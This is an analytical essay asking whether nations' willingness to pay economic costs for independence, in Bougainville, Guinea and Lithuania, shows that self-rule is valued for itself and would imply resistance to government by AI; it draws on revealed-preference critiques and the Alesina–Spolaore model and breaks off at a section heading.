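# What Peoples Have Paid for Independence, and Whether It Shows That Self-Rule Is Valued for Itself

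## What it means for a people to pay for self-rule

In late 2019, 176,928 people in Bougainville, an autonomous region of Papua New Guinea, voted for independence and 3,043 voted for greater autonomy. The majority chose independence even though Bougainville's economy relied on money from the central government (The Japan Times, *Bougainville people vote to create world's newest nation*, 2019).

Other peoples have made similar choices. Colonies and provinces have left larger states even though independence threatened to make them poorer, and some did become poorer. They sought self-rule, meaning government by institutions that a people regards as its own. Self-rule can be autonomy within a larger state, which Bougainville already has, or independence (full statehood), which is its strongest form.

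If people will give up income to run their own affairs, it seems they must value self-rule for itself, and not merely for what it brings them. Some go further and argue that because people have turned down a richer life under foreign rule, humans would also resist government by AI (AI systems making binding public decisions), even if it governed them better.

That is a long way to travel from a ballot box. The inference needs four premises, and each of them can fail while the others hold:

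1. Independence had a real cost.
2. People knew the cost and accepted it.
3. What they bought was self-rule, and not something that came with it.
4. The same motive would operate towards government by AI.

None of these is easy to establish, even in Bougainville, where the referendum was nearly unanimous. The cost is still a forecast, and nobody has yet paid anything for statehood, because Papua New Guinea's parliament voted 81 to 25 in December 2026 against ratifying the result, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *PNG rejects independence for Bougainville region*. Before the referendum, Chand's slides *Achieving self reliance in Bougainville* put the cost of independence at two to three times the 2017 budget, of which the region raised 13 per cent itself.

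Voters may not have believed such figures. A paper from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, which Nick Baker summarised for SBS News before the vote, judged that Bougainville was not ready for independence but that most Bougainvilleans saw no alternative to it. On that account, they seem to have accepted the hardship knowingly. But the Lowy Institute's *Bougainville's future*, written after the vote, criticises the slogan of "independence or nothing" for encouraging people to think of independence as the cure for their development problems. A voter who thinks so is supporting independence for the development she expects it to bring, rather than accepting a loss for the sake of self-rule.

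Independence also offered Bougainville a larger share of its mining wealth. While the Panguna copper mine was running, Bougainville supplied about 44 per cent of Papua New Guinea's export earnings and, by the Lowy Institute's account, got back two per cent of the profits. Someone could vote for independence to get that money and care very little who sits in the ministries. The motive matters for AI because a wish to decide one's own affairs might carry over to rule by a machine, but resentment of one particular government would not.

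### Choices, answers and prices

A shopper who buys free-range eggs when cheaper ones are beside them has a revealed preference for free-range, meaning one inferred from her choice. If she only tells an interviewer that she would buy them, she has given a stated preference. Either can mislead, since she may misread the label in the shop, and she gives up nothing by answering the interviewer. Peoples reveal their preferences through referendums, declarations of independence and wars, and state them mostly in opinion polls. Economists have tended to trust choices more, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out that people also have preferences among things they are in no position to choose between, and that one way to learn about those is to ask. People are still largely in no position to choose or reject government by AI, so asking is one way to learn their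 preferences about it.

Willingness to pay is the largest loss that a person or a people would accept to get something, which may be more than the price they actually pay. Someone who buys an umbrella for £10 in the rain might have paid £30, so the sale shows only that the umbrella was worth at least £10 to him. Suppose a voter expects independence to cost her £500 a year and votes for it. Assuming she votes as she would if the decision were hers alone, everything she expects from independence is together worth at least £500 a year to her. That is a big assumption, because one vote almost never decides a referendum. Her vote also doesn't show how much of that value comes from self-rule itself and how much from a fairer share of mining revenue or schools that teach in her own language. If independence ends up costing her £2,000 a year, her vote is still evidence only that she was willing to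 lose the £500 she expected.

Dividing the sum requires separating what she values for itself from what she values as a means. Most people value money as a means, and would have no use for it if it bought nothing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person's preference between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks likewise depends on whether she wants warmth or shelter. But most people value a friend's company for itself, and would not swap it for a service that supplied the same dinners and lifts to the airport.

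A people values self-rule for itself if it wants self-rule even when it brings no better results. A clean test would change only who governs and hold taxes, schools, safety and incomes equal, but no historical case meets those conditions. Valuing something for itself also does not mean valuing it without limit. A man may love his garden for its own sake and still sell it for a high enough price. In the same way, a people that votes to stay in a larger state has not shown that it values self-rule only for its results.

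### What a choice leaves out

The philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Amartya Sen have both criticised inferring preferences from choices, and their criticisms apply directly to the claim that a people's choice of independence shows how it values self-rule. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, called revealed preference an unclear notion and wanted economists to abandon it. Choices come from preferences and beliefs together, so nobody can work out the preferences without knowing the beliefs. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, retells the argument with an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste, mistaking it for avocado cream. An observer who went by the choice alone would conclude that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful, and would make bad predictions about what Sam will eat next.

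A people that votes for independence expecting to grow rich, and then grows poor, is in Sam's position. Economists may be able to measure its losses precisely, but to learn what it was willing to lose, they need evidence of what people believed when they voted.

Beck raises another objection, about causes. On the strictest version of the theory, a preference is just a pattern of choice. A preference for independence then cannot explain a vote for independence, because that would amount to saying that people chose it because they chose it. Recent defenders of the theory, including Thoma, argue that economists often have good reason to leave the causes of choice unexamined. That may be reasonable when forecasting the demand for coffee. But the argument about AI extends a motive from a setting where people have made the choice to one where almost nobody has, which requires examining what caused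 the choice.

In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", Sen objected that economists give a person a single preference ordering and use it to represent her interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual choices. He wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool" (quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006).

The same essay separates self-interest from sympathy and from commitment, as Peter and Schmid (2005) recount in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*. With sympathy, other people's suffering makes me feel worse, so helping them also helps me. With commitment, I act because I think I ought to, even though I expect another choice would leave me better off. A Bougainvillean who votes for independence because she feels she owes it to relatives who died in the civil war of the 1990s is acting from commitment. Her ballot looks the same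 as that of a neighbour who expects better roads. She may well expect to lose by independence, so her vote doesn't prove that it would make her better off. Feeling that she owes it to the dead is also not quite the same as wanting self-rule for itself.

Choices can also depend on what other options are available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in discussing Sen, gives the example of Erna, a polite dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the basket when the alternative is no dessert, but would take the apple if there were also an orange. No single ranking of "apple" and "nothing" fits both choices, but both make sense as good manners. Sen (1993) concluded more generally, in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, that one cannot call a set of choices consistent or inconsistent without looking at something outside them, such as aims, values or norms.

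Referendums also limit voters to a set of options. Bougainville's ballot offered independence or greater autonomy, but not the existing arrangement. A voter might welcome greater autonomy if a friendly government proposed it unasked, but think much less of it when it appears only as the alternative to independence.

### Income and welfare

If a nurse leaves a well-paid post in the capital for a worse-paid one near her ageing parents, her income falls, but hardly anyone would conclude that she must be worse off. Likewise, a people whose income falls is not necessarily worse off, although arguments about secession often treat the two as the same.

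How much income and welfare differ depends on what welfare is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several conceptions of it. On a material view, welfare consists in access to food, shelter, health care and the other necessities (and perhaps luxuries) of life. Income is a fair but imperfect guide to welfare in this sense, since a country with lower incomes but better clinics could still have more of it. On a wish-based view, people have more welfare the more their wishes come true, so fulfilling a strong enough wish for self-rule can outweigh a good deal of lost income. Others identify welfare with a state of mind such as happiness, so one would have to find out how people felt some years after independence.

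The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore write in *What's Happening to the Number and Size of Nations?*, published by E-International Relations, that citizens' preferences about borders involve culture and identity as well as economic costs and benefits. An estimate that secession cut incomes by a tenth would therefore measure the economic cost, but it would not show whether the people who seceded were worse off by their own standards.

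The opposite mistake is to treat whatever people choose as best for them by definition. Then no people can ever have paid too much, and "it was worth it to them" means only "they chose it". Sen's distinctions guard against this, and Hausman (2012), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, agrees at least that one cannot sensibly define preferences as expected benefit. It is safer to count the cost in measurable things, such as income, and to argue separately about what people got in return.

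### From a majority to a people, and from valued to valuable

Polls about what voters expected and experiments that hold results equal can fix some of these weaknesses. But two gaps would remain even with a perfect record of every choice anyone ever made.

There can be a gap between a majority voting for independence and "the people" wanting it. The gap is small in Bougainville, where IFES's *Bougainville Referendum Results Announced* (2019) gives 97.7 per cent for independence on a turnout of 87.4 per cent, or about 85 per cent of the electorate. Had 52 per cent chosen independence on a turnout of 60 per cent, only 31 per cent of the electorate would have voted for it, and "the people" would have to include a great many who stayed at home or voted against it. Those who voted against independence also pay for it. A majority can even accept losses that fall mainly on others, as when pensioners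 carry the vote and the young lose their jobs.

The problem gets worse with more than two options. Suppose there are three equal groups of voters. The first ranks independence first, autonomy second and the status quo last. The second ranks autonomy first, the status quo second and independence last. The third ranks the status quo first, independence second and autonomy last, because it would rather have a clean break than a half-measure. Two-thirds of voters then prefer independence to autonomy, two-thirds prefer autonomy to the status quo, and two-thirds prefer the status quo to independence. This is Condorcet's paradox, and when it occurs, what "the people" want depends on which two options are on the ballot.

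Political leaders negotiated independence for many colonies without a referendum. Leaders stand to gain offices that do not exist in a province, and they pay partly with other people's money. Their willingness to pay is therefore weak evidence of what anyone else would pay.

The other gap is between people valuing self-rule and self-rule being valuable. Many gentlemen once valued their honour enough to fight duels for it, but this is little evidence that duelling was worthwhile. The wish-based view of welfare narrows the gap, since it holds that getting what one wants is itself good. But it has trouble with misinformed and self-defeating wishes, so its defenders usually count only the wishes people would have if they were calm, fully informed and reasoning without error. People are rarely in that state during an independence campaign. Someone must also decide which wishes to discard, and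 independence movements have usually objected to rulers who claim to know what their subjects would want if they thought clearly.

Whether people would resist an AI government that served them well depends on what they value. Whether they would be right to resist is a separate question about what is in fact valuable, which no record of referendums can settle.

### Three views of the record

Readers of the historical record disagree mainly about the first three premises. One view is that peoples value self-rule for itself, so they knowingly accepted a real loss in order to govern themselves. A second view, which Alesina and Spolaore put into a formal model, is that people accepted the loss to get policies closer to their wishes, and self-rule was the means. A third view is that nobody knowingly accepted a loss, because there was none, or the voters did not believe in it, or it fell on people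 other than those who chose. Only the first view directly supports the prediction about AI. If the second is right, people might well welcome an AI that suited them better than their own politicians do.

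## The view that peoples value self-rule for itself

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, a lecture he gave at Oxford in October 1958, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin tried to explain why some peoples who had fewer rights after independence than under colonial administrators still said, apparently sincerely, that they were freer. This baffled many liberals of his day. Berlin thought these peoples had wanted something besides rights, which he called recognition. A person's sense of who she is depends partly on how others see her. If foreigners govern her, however kindly, she may feel that they see her as not quite grown up. She may then prefer to be "bullied and misgoverned" by one of her own people, who at least treats her as an equal and a rival.

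Berlin imagines a foreign administrator who is cautious, just, gentle and well-meaning, and whose subjects still object to him. Berlin treats the question of who governs as separate from how well they govern or how much they leave people alone. He borrows Kant's remark that paternalism is the greatest despotism imaginable, and explains that it insults people who think themselves entitled to run their own lives, which better policies would not change.

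It is less clear that people who want recognition value self-rule for itself. If they want self-rule only as a way to get respect, a foreign government that gave them respect in some other way could satisfy them. Berlin thinks no foreigner could do this, because only members of the society to which a person feels she belongs can give her recognition, and their recognition is worth having only if their society is free enough from outside control. Presumably an AI system could not do it either, unless people came to think of it as theirs. Berlin's wording allows for that, since he writes of "somebody or something" that people can regard as their own.

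He writes only that people "may" prefer misrule by members of their own group and "sometimes" do, and does not say how common the preference is or what anyone would give up for it. He also does not think they are right to call it freedom. In a variant of the passage, printed in *Corrections to Liberty*, he wrote that "status is one thing, liberty another".

### Makers and takers

The political philosopher Anna Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking why it was right to end colonial rule. One reason is that colonial governments were cruel, some of them monstrously. Up to half the inhabitants of the Congo Free State died under King Leopold. But if cruelty were the only reason, a reformed colonial government that protected everyone's basic rights could have stayed on without wronging anybody. Stilz thinks most people will find this hard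 to accept.

Another answer is that colonial subjects had no vote. Stilz tests this with an invented case in which France overthrew Gaddafi in 2011, annexed Libya, governed it justly and gave every Libyan the same vote as every other French citizen. Stilz thinks the Libyans would still have a complaint. A referendum on the annexation across France and Libya together would not help, because the French would outvote them. Ireland and Algeria come fairly close to this case. Ireland elected members to the British parliament from 1801 until it became independent in 1922, and France gave Algerians full citizenship in the 1950s.

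Her answer is that citizens are "makers" of their institutions as well as "takers" of what those institutions provide, and that a benevolent annexer satisfies them only as takers. She compares a state to a university department. She often disagrees with her colleagues about whom to hire, but if the dean overruled them she would feel disrespected, even if he appointed the candidate she had wanted. Not everyone feels this way about a state. Albert Einstein reportedly regarded his allegiance to a government as a business matter, similar to his dealings with a life insurance company.

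One might doubt that anybody "makes" a state of fifty million people. Stilz (2019), in *Refining the Political Autonomy Account*, takes up this difficulty, and her earlier article contains a reply to it. Citizens keep a state going by obeying its laws, paying its taxes and working with its officials, and someone can value her part in a joint project without having much influence over it. (Stilz says that she values her university although she skips the college-wide faculty meetings and could not name all the deans.)

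This argument concerns what people have reason to want. Stilz acknowledges that whether they do want it, and how badly, is a question of fact. In a footnote, she considers the objection that what people say is weak evidence and that most citizens are really like Einstein. She replies that, if so, benevolent annexation would cause no outcry, whereas she believes most people would protest strongly. She may well be right, but this is a prediction. Surveys in wartime Ukraine provide more direct evidence.

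Stilz's best cases also involve rulers with a bad record. She compares a colonised people to the wife of a reformed alcoholic, who may reasonably leave him even though he is now sober and loving. The analogy is good, but leaving one husband does not show that a woman would rather live alone than with any other. Likewise, the Irish may have wanted above all to be rid of the British. Hawaii's history supports the same reading. American planters overthrew its monarchy in 1893 and the United States annexed it five years later, yet in the 1950s more than nine in ten voters chose statehood, though the ballot did not offer independence. Stilz concludes that people can come to affirm a state that began by conquering them. If so, people who want to be makers of their institutions need not insist on a government that their own ancestors created.

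The political theorist David Miller objects that theories like Stilz's tacitly rely on the political identities they are supposed to do without. The Libyans in her example already think of themselves as Libyans, which is why they object to annexation by France but not to the union of Tripoli with Benghazi. Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz are more willing to start from such identities, but they defend self-rule mainly as a means to a group's well-being.

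### Whether money comes second

The political scientist Walker Connor considered national identity fundamental. In *Ethnonationalism* (1994), he defined a nation as a group of people who believe they share ancestry, and he regarded loyalty to it as essentially emotional, as UnHerd recounts. One chapter is titled "The Seductive Lure of Economic Explanations".

Connor concluded that economic grievances can aggravate a national conflict but are seldom its root. Economic explanations are appealing because incomes differ between the regions of almost every country and national groups tend to live in different regions, so observers who look for an economic grievance behind a national movement nearly always find one. But they would also find one in places with no national movement. And movements have arisen among groups richer than the rest of their state, such as the Basques and Catalans, as well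 as among poorer ones, such as the Corsicans.

Connor's conclusion may not follow, because rich and poor groups could both have economic reasons for leaving. The rich may be tired of subsidising others, and the poor may think others are exploiting them. Connor's case would be stronger if the groups that expected to lose money by leaving tried to leave anyway. Donald Horowitz, another political scientist, reported that they did.

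Horowitz (1981), in *Patterns of Ethnic Separatism*, asked why some regional groups try to leave their states while others do not. He sorted them by the position of the group and the wealth of its region. He called groups "advanced" or "backward", depending chiefly on how much education they had and how many modern jobs they held. A group can be advanced even if its region is poor, often because many of its members have found work elsewhere in the country.

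| Group and region | When and how often it tries to secede | How it treats the economic cost | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group, poor region | Early, frequently | Secedes despite the cost | Southern Sudanese; Karen in Burma |
| Advantaged group, poor region | Late, fairly often | Secedes once discrimination or violence has removed the benefits of staying | Igbo in Nigeria; Tamils in Sri Lanka |
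| Advantaged group, rich region | Late, rarely | Secedes only if the cost is low | Basques in Spain; Sikhs in Indian Punjab |
| Disadvantaged group, rich region | Early, rarely | Gives it little weight | Lunda in Katanga |

Disadvantaged groups in poor regions have the most to lose from secession, because the central government often spends more in their region than it collects there, and they have few skilled people to staff a new state. Yet on Horowitz's account they secede early and often. Comparison between groups is part of the reason. According to adambrown.info's *Horowitz ethnic groups in conflict*, a summary of his later book, people judge their own worth by how their group compares with others, and colonial policy had labelled some groups as behind. When better-educated outsiders arrive to run the district office, the locals feel this comparison every day, an experience very close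 to what Berlin described.

Jobs are also part of the explanation, however. A graduate from a disadvantaged group who cannot get a civil service post may do very well out of independence, while the farmers in his village lose the subsidy. Horowitz's classification records what movements did, which may reflect their leaders' interests more than those of the whole group. The word "frequently" is also a problem. Many of the distinct regional groups in post-colonial Asia and Africa were disadvantaged groups in poor regions, so we would expect them to supply many of the secessions even if they were no keener to leave than other groups. To show that they were keener, we would need to count the similar groups that did not try to secede.

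Even so, Horowitz's finding is hard to reconcile with the view that secession is simply a search for higher incomes. It also shows the need to look for cases in which ordinary people voted after being told what they would lose through independence.

### Guinea, 1958

A month before Berlin's lecture, Charles de Gaulle asked voters in France and its overseas territories to approve a new constitution. African territories that voted Yes would join a French Community and run their internal affairs, while France kept control of defence, foreign policy and the currency. Any that voted No would become independent immediately, without French help.

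When de Gaulle visited Conakry, Guinea's capital, on 25 August 1958, Sékou Touré, the head of the territory's government, told him in front of a large crowd that Guineans preferred poverty in freedom to riches in slavery. De Gaulle answered that Guinea was free to vote No and that France would not obstruct it, but that there would be consequences. On 28 September, 1,136,324 Guineans voted No and 56,981 voted Yes. All the other African territories voted Yes, most by more than nine to one.

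France responded within weeks by stopping its aid and recalling most of its administrators, teachers, doctors and engineers, some of whom destroyed files or took equipment as they left. It also delayed recognising the new state. Ghana, which had been independent for only a year and a half, promised Guinea a loan of £10 million.

Guinea's No vote is more simply explained by the strength of its main party than by a people's apparent choice to be poor and free. A No vote carried the same threat in every territory, yet over 99 per cent voted Yes across the border in Côte d'Ivoire, and it is hard to believe that Guineans wanted self-rule so much more than their neighbours. People seem to have voted as the strongest local party asked them to. In Côte d'Ivoire, Félix Houphouët-Boigny campaigned for Yes. In Guinea, Touré's Democratic Party of Guinea had won 56 of the 60 seats in the territorial assembly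 in 1957, and his government had then abolished the canton chiefs, through whom French officials elsewhere could still deliver the rural vote. Niger's head of government, Djibo Bakary, also called for a No, but it got only about 22 per cent of the vote because his party was weaker and the chiefs and the French administration worked against him.

In the historian Elizabeth Schmidt's account, trade unionists, students and the party's women's and youth wings had been pressing for independence while Touré was still trying to get better terms from de Gaulle, and the party settled on No only on 14 September, two weeks before the vote. If so, the party was passing on a demand from below as well as creating one. But activists are unusual, and their enthusiasm is weak evidence of what a million other voters would have done without a party to tell them.

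It is also doubtful that Guineans accepted losses as great as those they suffered. Touré hoped to stay in the franc zone and keep some association with France, and he continued to ask for an association after the vote. Guinea had some of the largest bauxite deposits in the world, and a foreign consortium was already building an alumina plant at Fria. A well-informed Guinean could reasonably have expected a few hard years followed by prosperity.

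Two points still hold despite all this. First, Touré chose to present independence as a sacrifice. A politician who wants votes does not usually bring up poverty unless he thinks his audience will cheer, and this audience did. Second, voters had heard the threat from the man who would carry it out. Their votes are therefore some evidence that many Guineans would accept a loss, of unknown size, to end French rule. They are much weaker evidence about foreign rule in general, because "slavery" was partly literal in Guinea. France had abolished forced labour in its African colonies only in 1946, and many of the voters would have done some.

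### Lithuania, 1990–91

Lithuanians suffered some of the consequences of seeking independence before they voted on it. The country had been independent between the world wars, until the Soviet Union annexed it in 1940. On 11 March 1990 its newly elected parliament declared independence restored, by 124 votes to none with six abstentions. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, had already indicated that leaving would be expensive, and press reports that week put his demand for compensation at 21 billion roubles.

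In April Moscow cut off Lithuania's oil and most of its gas. The government rationed petrol, and factories closed for lack of fuel and materials. After about ten weeks the parliament offered to suspend the declaration for a hundred days from the start of negotiations, and Moscow lifted the blockade. Lithuania's leaders had made a concession under pressure, but they never withdrew the declaration. In January 1991 Soviet troops stormed the television tower in Vilnius, and fourteen civilians died. On 9 February the government asked voters whether they wanted Lithuania to be an independent democratic republic. Turnout was about 85 per cent, and about 90 per cent of those who voted said yes, which comes to three-quarters of the electorate.

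This answers one of the objections to inferring preferences from choices, which is that people may misunderstand what they are choosing. Sam, for example, ate the wasabi because he thought it was avocado. The Lithuanians had already experienced some of the hardship that came with seeking independence when they chose to continue.

But Lithuanians had experienced the hardships of staying in the Soviet Union as well as those of leaving it. The Soviet economy was shrinking and its shops were emptying. A Lithuanian in 1991 could not count on keeping her 1985 income by staying in a failing union, while an independent Lithuania could hope to trade with much richer countries across the Baltic. She might have put up with a winter without petrol because she expected to be better off later, as a student puts up with a low income. Independence also came with other things that she might have wanted more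 than self-rule itself, such as free elections, private property and an end to the secret police. The ballot question combined independence with democracy in the phrase "independent democratic republic", so nobody can tell from the result how many people would have voted for an independent Lithuania that was not democratic, or for a democratic Soviet Union.

Soviet decline only partly explains why Lithuanians accepted hardship for independence. In the spring of 1990 hardly anyone expected the Soviet Union to disappear by the end of 1991, and Western governments were refusing to recognise Lithuania. Lithuanians did not know how long the hardship would last or whether it would achieve anything. If they had cared only about income, the cautious course would have been to wait and let another republic go first.

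The political scientist David Siroky argues that groups that have recently lost their autonomy are more likely to turn separatist than groups that still have it or never had it, partly because they resent their loss of status. Lithuania had lost its independence fifty years earlier, which is not very recent, but many Lithuanians had grown up in the independent state, and the parliament was careful to say that it was restoring independence. People may fight harder to recover self-rule than to gain it for the first time. If so, the Lithuanian case is more relevant to AI than it first appears, since humans would be giving up self-rule they already have.

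But in 2003 about 91 per cent of Lithuanians who voted chose to join the European Union, and so to accept laws made partly by foreigners. This would puzzle someone who strictly believes in self-rule whatever the sacrifice, but it fits Stilz's view, because Lithuanians joined by their own decision and have a share in making those laws. In 1991, by contrast, they had rejected an outside authority that had annexed their country and was shooting at them.

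### Bougainville, 2019–26

Bougainville had very little money of its own when it voted in 2019, and it has little now. Harlyne Joku reports in *Bougainville Independence From PNG Could Change Geopolitical Landscape* that the region raises 46.74 million kina a year (about US$10 million), which is 5.5 per cent of its 2026 budget. Chand puts the 2017 share at 13 per cent. If the two figures cover the same kinds of revenue, Bougainville now funds a smaller share of its budget than it did before the vote.

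Papua New Guinea's government has since named a target. Christina Persico of RNZ Pacific reports that the prime minister, James Marape, wanted Bougainville to fund at least 70 per cent of its budget from its own revenue over a five-year period, as part of a fifteen-year transition. At the budget's present size, Bougainville would have to raise about thirteen times as much as it does now. Its president, Ishmael Toroama, proposed a much faster timetable, with self-government from 1 September 2027 and independence in 2030.

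On 2 December 2026, the parliament in Port Moresby rejected the motion to ratify the referendum, with votes in favour falling far short of the 89 (out of 118) needed. Infobae's *Aunque obtuvo más del 97% en un plebiscito, Papúa Nueva Guinea rechaza* (2026) reports that Marape proposed fifteen years of self-government and economic development before parliament returned to the matter, on the principle that economic independence must come before political independence. Toroama replied that the vote was not the final answer and that his government would keep seeking independence within the law.

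The disagreement between Marape and Toroama is close to the question of whether peoples value self-rule for itself. Marape offers independence once Bougainville can afford it, and Toroama wants it sooner. Toroama argues for it without promising that anyone will be richer. *Bougainville presses for self-government by 2027, independence by 2030* (Tawanakoro 2026) reports at length a statement in which he appeals to the referendum, the 2001 peace agreement and the constitution, and says that his position does not rest on "emotion or convenience". These are claims about what Bougainvilleans have a right to. James Tanis, a former president of the region, told Joku that only an independent Bougainville can choose its own international friends, which is a reason for independence that Stilz would recognise.

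Toroama's government still cares about the cost. Its treasury minister, Albert Punghau, said that the vote must be matched by "fiscal readiness", and PINA's *Bougainville sets June 2027 deadline for self-government preparations* (2026) lists fiscal self-reliance among seven priorities Toroama wants his officials to deliver by June. If these leaders expect to close the gap, it is less clear that they are accepting a loss.

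The war is the most likely rival explanation for the voters' own choice. The conflict, which began in the late 1980s, killed up to 15,000 people in a region that now has about 300,000. Someone whose village lived through it may want independence mainly so that Papua New Guinea's army can never come back. Safety, though very important, is a result of government, so a person who votes for independence to be safe is not valuing self-rule for itself.

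The war cannot be the whole explanation, because the wish to separate is older. Bougainville's leaders first declared independence on 1 September 1975, two weeks before Papua New Guinea itself became independent, and Toroama's date for self-government falls on the anniversary of that declaration. But the Panguna copper mine had opened in 1972, and local people were already angry about the damage it did and where its profits went. Earlier still, in 1962, before anyone had begun to develop the mine, people at Kieta told a visiting United Nations mission that they were unhappy with Australia, which then administered the territory, and asked for the United States to take over. They evidently wanted rulers who would treat them better, and did not insist that those rulers be Bougainvilleans.

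Copper is still a motive. Panguna still holds more than five million tonnes of it, along with 19 million ounces of gold, according to Head Topics' *Papua New Guinea Parliament Rejects Bougainville Independence Bid 81 to 25*, a digest of press reports. Hürriyet Daily News reports that few people expected Papua New Guinea to let Bougainville go, partly because it feared losing access to the region's minerals. A voter could have expected Bougainville to be poor for a decade and comfortable after that.

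Yet the mine explains less of the vote than it seems to, because the 2019 ballot also offered greater autonomy, and fewer than one voter in forty chose it. Bougainville has had autonomy since 2005, with its own constitution, president and parliament, and Joku notes that its powers extend to natural resources and public services. Anyone who mainly wanted better schools or a larger share of the copper could have hoped to get them through greater autonomy, and could have kept the money from Port Moresby too.

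Some of the rest probably did not trust autonomy to last, because it depends on the larger state keeping its promises. Toroama complained in June 2026 that recent events had violated agreements made since the referendum. These voters would value independence as a means of protecting themselves against broken promises. Others, after a war and fourteen years of running part of their own affairs, may simply have wanted a country. Both groups voted for independence, and neither has yet had to live on 5.5 per cent of the budget.

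## The view that independence buys a better-fitting government

Many people in Bougainville and Lithuania might have voted for independence even if they hadn't cared who governed them, so long as the government did what they wanted at a reasonable cost. A large state costs less per person because more taxpayers share the expense of its courts, army and embassies, but it must settle on one set of laws for people who want different things. Someone who dislikes the compromise may prefer to pay more for a smaller state that suits her better.

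Economists call a citizen's loss from policies she does not want a heterogeneity cost. She can want to be rid of it without valuing self-rule for itself. In *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997), Alesina and Spolaore modeled the trade-off between this cost and the benefits of a larger country. The model is simple enough to work through by hand, and they developed it further in a 2003 book, *The Size of Nations*.

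### A world on a line

In the model, the world's people are spread evenly along a line of length one. A person's position represents both where she lives and which policies she prefers, so neighbours want similar policies. Each country is a stretch of the line with one government. Its citizens vote on the government's position, which determines both its location and its policies, and they choose the midpoint. Each government costs the same amount, k, however many people it serves, and its citizens share the cost equally.

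Radax (2009), in *The number and size of nations revisited*, writes a person's utility in the model as:

g(1 − a × distance) + income − tax

Here g is the benefit of a government exactly where she wants it, and a measures how fast that benefit shrinks as the government gets further away. Incomes are fixed, so borders affect her only through distance and tax. Her burden is therefore her tax plus her heterogeneity cost, which is ga × distance.

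Now divide the line into N equal countries. Each holds 1/N of the people, so the tax per head is kN. Distances within a country run from zero at the capital to 1/(2N) at the border, which makes the average 1/(4N). The average burden is:

ga/(4N) + kN

Adding countries lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest when the last country added costs as much in tax as it saves in distance, which happens when k = ga/(4N²). So the efficient number of countries, meaning the number with the lowest average burden, is:

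N = √(ga/4k)

Majority voting produces more countries than that:

N = √(ga/2k)

The 4 becomes a 2 because the average citizen does not decide the country's size. Shortening a country slightly brings its average resident closer to the government by a quarter of the reduction, and a resident at the border closer by half. Staal (2006), in *Country size and publicly provided goods*, works out what happens when border residents choose which country to join and when citizens vote on their country's size in referendums. Both rules lead to the second formula if the benefit and cost of a government are fixed, as they are here.

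Take ga = 100 and k = 1. The efficient number is √25, or 5, and the stable number is √50, or about 7.

| | Five countries | Seven countries |
|---|---|---|
| Tax per head | 5 | 7 |
| Average heterogeneity cost | 5 | 3.6 |
| Average burden | 10 | 10.6 |
| Burden of a person at a border | 15 | 14.1 |
| Burden of a person at a capital | 5 | 7 |

Voters increase the number of countries from five to seven in two steps. If people in the five countries vote on a map with six, about 53 per cent in each would gain and vote for it. If people in the six then vote on a map with seven, about 51 per cent in each are in favour. A proposal for eight fails in every country. The winners outnumber the losers at both steps, but they gain less in total than the losers lose, so the average burden rises.

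The people who lose from the break-up are mostly those who lived near a capital and already had roughly the government they wanted. Someone at the middle of the line lives in a capital both before and after the break-up, and her burden rises from 5 to 7. The burden falls from 15 to 14.1 for someone at the end of the line, who lives at the edge of a country in both cases. Before the break-up he paid the same tax as she did for a government worth much less to him, and he has no reason to consider her loss when he votes.

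Nobody on this line values self-rule for itself, because the utility formula has no term for it. Yet a historian of this world would record that its peoples repeatedly chose smaller states at a real cost, and might well conclude that they loved independence. An economist who measured only money would find the sacrifice even more impressive, because taxes rose by 2 per head and national accounts would omit the average gain of 1.4 from better-fitting policies.

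### How much of this survives without the line

Some of the model's conclusions depend on people being spread evenly, which real populations are not. Radax tried various uneven distributions and had a computer search for the efficient and the stable maps. Alesina and Spolaore's claim that voters create too many countries held only when the population was close to even. In most other cases the result was ambiguous or voters created too few. In one of his examples, nearly half the world's people live on less than a fifth of the line. The efficient map has three countries, but voters settle on two, because people just outside the crowded country want to join it and share its low taxes.

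Etro (2003), in *Globalization and Political Geography*, found that when people decide how much their government spends, stable countries are too small if public services are close substitutes for things people could buy themselves, but may be too large otherwise. Staal allows bigger countries to provide more public goods and finds that people still have too strong an incentive to separate, although restrictive secession rules can stop them from doing so.

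So the model doesn't show that the world has too many countries. But the argument about self-rule rests on a weaker claim, that people who care only about policies and taxes can choose a costly break-up, and one believable example is enough to establish that. Spolaore (2012), in *The Economics of Political Borders*, gives an example with three regions of equal size (North, Centre and South).

To put his example into pounds, suppose a government costs £900 a head if a region pays for it alone and £300 if the three share it. The union follows the Centre's wishes, because the Centre's position is the compromise that wins a majority. People in the North and South would each pay £700 to be rid of its policies, and this £700 is their heterogeneity cost. Leaving adds only £600 to what they pay for government, so two-thirds of the voters choose to break up the union. Each of them is £100 better off,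 but each person in the Centre is £600 worse off. The Centre loses more from a break-up than the North and South together gain whenever the heterogeneity cost is between £600 and £900. Above £900 their gain is larger than the Centre's loss, and below £600 they would rather stay.

The Centre could prevent the breakup by paying every northerner and southerner £150 to stay. That would cost each person in the Centre £300, less than the £600 they would otherwise lose, and the other two regions would also be better off. The abstract of the 1995 version of *On the Number and Size of Nations* says that there will be too many countries only "without an appropriate redistributive scheme". Spolaore thinks such schemes are rare for good reasons. Nobody can observe how much a person dislikes a government, so everyone has an incentive to exaggerate. The payments might go from poor regions to rich ones.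 And once the North has agreed to stay, the Centre can stop paying, because budgets are much easier to change than borders.

In Spolaore's account, dictatorship can also hold a union together. A ruler who needs the support of only a third of the people can please the Centre, tax everyone and ignore the discontent in the North and South. If he then has to win elections, or loses power to people who do, that discontent begins to count, and the union may break up even though nobody's wishes have changed. This possibility complicates the reading of the end of the Soviet Union as an awakening of national feeling. Lithuanians could vote freely for the first time in more than sixty years, and perhaps the main change was that wishes they already had could now affect the outcome.

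### What a vote cannot separate

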